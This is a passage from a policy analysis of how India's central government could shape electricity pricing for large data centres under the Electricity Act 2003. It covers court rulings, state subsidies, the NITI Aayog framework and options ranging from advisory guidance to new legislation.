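Whatever happens to that petition, the central ministry could amend the notification so that every data centre above a certain load needs an impact assessment and a public hearing. It could also require developers to disclose their expected load and their electricity supplier. The public learned from an impact assessment which discom would supply Amazon's site at Thane. A rule about who pays for substations would be harder to defend as environmental protection.

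The state and its critics cite very different figures for water use. The News Minute reported that the two data centre parks that received clearance need about 500 kilolitres a day. Sarma puts the figure for a 1 GW data centre at 2.7 to 4.1 million gallons a day, at least 20 times as much. Cooling methods could explain much of the gap, since Google says it will avoid water cooling. The state's plan to bring water from the Godavari may give the Centre a say, because that river crosses several states.

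Central planners also depend on the states to tell them about planned data centres. In February 2025 the Ministry of Power expected only 200 MW of new data centre load at Visakhapatnam by 2031-32 (*Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India*, 2025). Eight months later the state announced Google's 1 GW project there. A duty to report large projects early would help the Centre plan transmission lines without taking any decision away from a state.

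Andhra Pradesh has continued to make its own rules. Its investment promotion board approved Adani Infra's data centre proposals in August 2026, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy. The state set a 70% renewable energy requirement for data centres in September, less than three weeks before Prasada's speech (Deccan Chronicle, *AP Sets 70% Renewable Energy Rule for Data Centres, Addresses Water Concerns*, 2026). Maharashtra and Gujarat ask for 51%.

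### What the Electricity Act leaves to the states

The Electricity Act of 2003 is a central law, but it leaves retail prices to the states' regulators. Under section 3, the Centre writes a National Electricity Policy and a separate tariff policy after consulting the states. Under sections 62 and 86, each state commission sets retail tariffs, grants distribution licences and regulates the price at which distribution companies buy power. The full text is on India Code, the government's online collection of laws.

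Section 61 requires a commission to consider several factors when it sets the terms for tariffs, including the two national policies, consumers' interests, the recovery of costs "in a reasonable manner" and a gradual move towards tariffs that reflect the cost of supply. A policy against passing data centres' costs to other consumers would fit well with these factors, but a commission would have to weigh it against the others.

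Section 62 would help a commission that wanted to put data centres in a separate tariff class. The commission may not show "undue preference" to any consumer, but it can charge different prices according to how steadily customers use power, how much they use, when and where they need it, at what voltage and for what purpose. It could therefore justify a lower tariff for steady demand or a higher one for heavy evening demand in a congested area. The list does not include a state's wish to attract investors, though a developer might try to argue that this falls under "purpose".

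The Centre cannot give orders to a state electricity commission. Section 107 of the Electricity Act 2003 lets it issue policy directions to the central commission, which regulates transmission between states. Section 108 gives each state government the same power over its own state's commission. The state government also appoints the commission's members from names recommended by a three-person panel. One panel member is the head of either the Central Electricity Authority or the central commission, so the Centre has some influence over these appointments, but the state government makes the final choice.

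The timetable for setting tariffs would delay the effect of any national policy. A commission has 120 days to decide on a discom's application, and it can ordinarily change a tariff only once in a financial year. A discom that wants to be sure of a new tariff on 1 April therefore has to apply by early December. If the Centre published its policy in 2027, many consumers would probably see no effect on their tariffs before April 2028.

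#### "Guided" by national policy

Under section 86, a state commission "shall be guided" by the national electricity and tariff policies. The Supreme Court of India (2022) interpreted those words in a dispute over a 1,000 MW power line into Mumbai. Maharashtra's commission had licensed an Adani company to build the line without competitive bidding. Tata Power objected that the Centre's 2016 tariff policy called for bidding on new projects.

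The court held that a commission must treat the tariff policy as a "material consideration", but as one of several. Tata had relied on an earlier ruling that the policy has the force of law. The judges replied that the earlier case addressed a different question, whether a change in the policy counted as a "change in law" under the rules for power contracts. They added that the central and state governments have only an advisory role in regulating tariffs, and that one aim of the Act was to give states "enough flexibility to develop their power sector in the manner they consider appropriate".

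A commission can't ignore a national policy on data centres. If it did, a consumer could challenge the tariff order at the appeals tribunal. But if the commission discussed the policy and gave good reasons for departing from it, the tribunal would probably uphold the order.

The same case shows how slowly a national policy can take effect. Under the 2016 policy, each state commission was to set a project cost above which bidding would be compulsory for lines within the state. More than six years later, in August 2022, Maharashtra's commission published a draft figure of Rs 200 crore.

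The Centre has firmer control over bidding. Under section 63, when a discom buys power through transparent bidding that follows central guidelines, the commission has to accept the resulting price. The Centre could use those guidelines to have discoms buy power for large data centres under separate contracts, so that it is priced separately from other consumers' power. But the guidelines govern only how bidding works, and the court found that they don't oblige a commission to choose bidding.

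### When a state promises a discount

A state government can lower a data centre's tariff below the one set by the commission, but section 65 requires it to compensate the discom in advance. If it doesn't pay, its instruction has no effect and the full tariff applies. This requirement holds regardless of any policy direction the state gives the commission.

If the state pays on time, taxpayers bear the cost. Other consumers are at risk if the state doesn't pay and the discom keeps charging the lower price. State governments own most discoms, so managers who ended the discount would be withdrawing a promise that their own shareholder had made to an important investor. If they keep it, a discount of Rs 1 a unit for the hypothetical 100 MW data centre leaves the discom short by Rs 70 crore a year, or 7 paise for each unit that its other customers use. The discom can borrow the money and later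 ask the commission to add the cost to tariffs. If the commission refused, the state would bear the loss as the discom's owner.

Delhi's discoms show how serious postponed costs can become, although their dispute was about the tariffs the commission had set, not an unpaid subsidy. In 2014, two of them petitioned the Supreme Court to recover costs that had built up over the years. They also asked it to stop power generators from cutting off their supply while the court worked out how to settle the dues, according to Supreme Court Cases.

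A state can avoid this danger by refunding developers after they have paid their full electricity bills. The discom then receives its money on time, and developers take the risk that the state pays late. The Centre could recommend this method to every state, and it would cost nothing extra for a state that already intended to pay.

Section 65 does not protect other customers when the commission itself approves a low price. Suppose a state wants data centres to pay 75% less to use local wires. If the government orders a discount from the commission's normal charge, it has to pay the discom the difference. If it instead persuades the commission to set a lower charge for data centres, it owes no subsidy, and the discom will try to recover the money from its other customers.

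### The forms a policy could take

The Centre can choose among at least five forms, and it could combine them.

| Form | Hold over the states | Speed | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory model | None | Immediate | Little |
| Revised electricity or tariff policy | Commissions have to consider it | Months to issue, possibly years to affect tariffs | Moderate, mostly when commissions apply it |
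| Central rules under the Electricity Act | Binding if they stay within the Act | Months | High if they touch tariffs, probably in court |
| Conditions on central tax breaks or grants | Bind only those who accept the money | As soon as a new scheme starts | Developers, and states that need the grants |
| New law | Binding | Slowest, because Parliament has to pass it | Highest |

#### The advisory route

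NITI Aayog's data centre framework is advisory. According to Hindustan Times, it is meant to help states make decisions without prescribing one approach or adding a layer of regulation. Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water* reports that states remain responsible for applying the framework and setting the conditions of approval. A state that approved a data centre without the recommended power plan would not break any law.

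Some of NITI Aayog's advice could still change how states behave. It wants each state to publish a list of the clearances a project needs, including the responsible authority, usual processing time and fee for each, according to *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres* (Raj, 2026). States would also add up their support for a project and compare it with the jobs, taxes and local purchases they expected in return. A state finance department could use that comparison to resist an expensive offer of support.

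The framework's advice on water is stricter than its advice on electricity prices. Raj reports that, under the framework, supplying water to a data centre should not reduce existing users' dependable supply. Press accounts mention no similar test for existing consumers' tariffs, only rules for dividing the cost of the grid.

The framework also proposes that MeitY periodically audit whether data centre operators have kept their commitments, The Indian Express reported. These audits would be in some tension with the promise of no new regulation. The Centre could publish the results, but only the state could suspend its own incentives, and a state that had just announced a large investment might be slow to do so.

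Developers and consultants mostly want something between pure advice and central control. EY favours a common national baseline that "need not displace state initiatives". Such a baseline would help most in states with few rules of their own. According to CEEW, only five of the 15 states with policies to attract data centres include explicit sustainability provisions in them. Shortly before Prasada's speech, Karnataka issued a new policy that combines rapid growth with tighter checks on power and water, Kava and Karunakaran report in *Karnataka’s new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus*. A weak national baseline could make it harder for states like Karnataka to keep stricter rules, because developers would point to the lower standard.

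#### Rules under the Act

Section 176 lets the Centre make rules "for carrying out the provisions of this Act". These rules take effect without a vote in Parliament, but both Houses can agree to change or annul them. The Centre has used this power on matters that affect tariffs. The Ministry of Power lists its 2005 rules on captive power plants under section 176, and it loosened those rules in March 2026. Maharashtra's commission also followed central rules when it capped the cross-subsidy surcharge.

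The ministry could use the same power to require separate accounts for large data centres, or to set a standard form for deposits and minimum payments. Either rule would support the commissions' work without setting any tariff. A rule that set the tariff for data centres would be much harder to defend legally, because the Act gives that decision to the commissions.

A reluctant state might also question whether central rules bind its commission. In the Mumbai power line case, the Supreme Court said a state commission's regulations must be consistent with the Act and with the rules that the state government makes. This argument may not succeed, because the relevant section refers to rules in general, not only to those of the state government, and the Court's decision did not depend on this point. Litigation over it could still delay a rule.

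The Central Electricity Authority can make binding technical regulations. Once it finalises its draft connection standards, large data centres in every state will have to install equipment that can receive signals from the grid's control room, without the states having to adopt the standards first. Technical rules are therefore the easiest part of a national policy to enforce, but they cover equipment and operation, not how costs are divided.

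#### Conditions on central money

The Centre can attach conditions to its own taxes without any state's consent. It could have made the tax holiday until 2047 conditional on proof that a data centre pays the full cost of its electricity supply. MeitY's 2025 draft already used tax conditions for other purposes.

A condition attached to the tax holiday would be difficult to apply because the company that gets the holiday may not be the one with the electricity connection. At Visakhapatnam, for example, companies owned by Adani Infra hold the land. The condition would have to make the cloud provider responsible for what its landlord pays the discom. It would also not cover Indian operators that don't qualify for the holiday.

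The Centre could use grants to influence the states. It is paying for part of the new transmission lines and storage that states want, and in return it could ask the states to publish data centres' load and the cost of serving them. A state that badly needs the money would probably agree, but a richer one could refuse, and the states most likely to attract data centres include some of the richest.

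#### A new law

Parliament could settle the matter by amending the Electricity Act. The Act now requires a commission to be guided by the principle that tariffs "progressively" reflect the cost of supply. The Ministry of Power's *Seeking comments on Draft Electricity Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) contains a small but important change to this wording, so that tariffs would reflect the cost of supply and "progressively" would apply only to the reduction of cross-subsidies.

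This would strengthen the case against charging data centres less than they cost to serve. But, like a separate tariff class priced at cost, it would also help data centres that pay more than they cost to serve to argue for a lower tariff.

Another clause, on the standards of service that discoms owe their customers, offers a better model for Prasada's aim. State commissions would still set these standards, but not below a minimum that the Centre prescribes. Parliament could similarly set a national minimum for what data centres pay towards the cost of their supply and let each state require more. States that compete on price would object because the minimum would limit what they could offer, though some might privately welcome a rule that stopped their neighbours from undercutting them.

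### Promises already made

States have promised some developers discounts for 15, 20 or 25 years. An advisory policy would leave them all in place. Most binding policies would too if the state pays for the discount from its budget, because the Centre has no general power to stop a state from spending its own money on an investor.

Promises that depend on the commission are less secure. A state government can promise a developer an industrial tariff or a reduced charge for using the wires, but the commission sets both and can change them in a later order. If a commission raised the tariff for data centres in response to a revised national policy, existing sites would normally pay it too. The developer could then ask the state to make up the difference, which would move the cost from other consumers to taxpayers.

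Developers could also go to court. Indian judges can hold a government to a promise that an investor relied on, though they may release the government from it when the public interest is strong enough. A promise by a state's executive does not stop Parliament from changing the law. Developers would have a stronger claim for money they had already spent on a building than for savings they expected in 2045.

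The Centre will probably want to exempt existing projects to avoid such disputes, and the policy's reach would then depend heavily on the cut-off date. India has about 1.6 GW of data centres in operation, while developers have applied for grid connections for about 17 GW. If the policy exempted only sites that were already running, it would cover nearly all of the expected growth. If it exempted every project to which a state had promised incentives, it would not apply to Google's site and many of the other large ones, and developers still negotiating would hurry to sign before the deadline.
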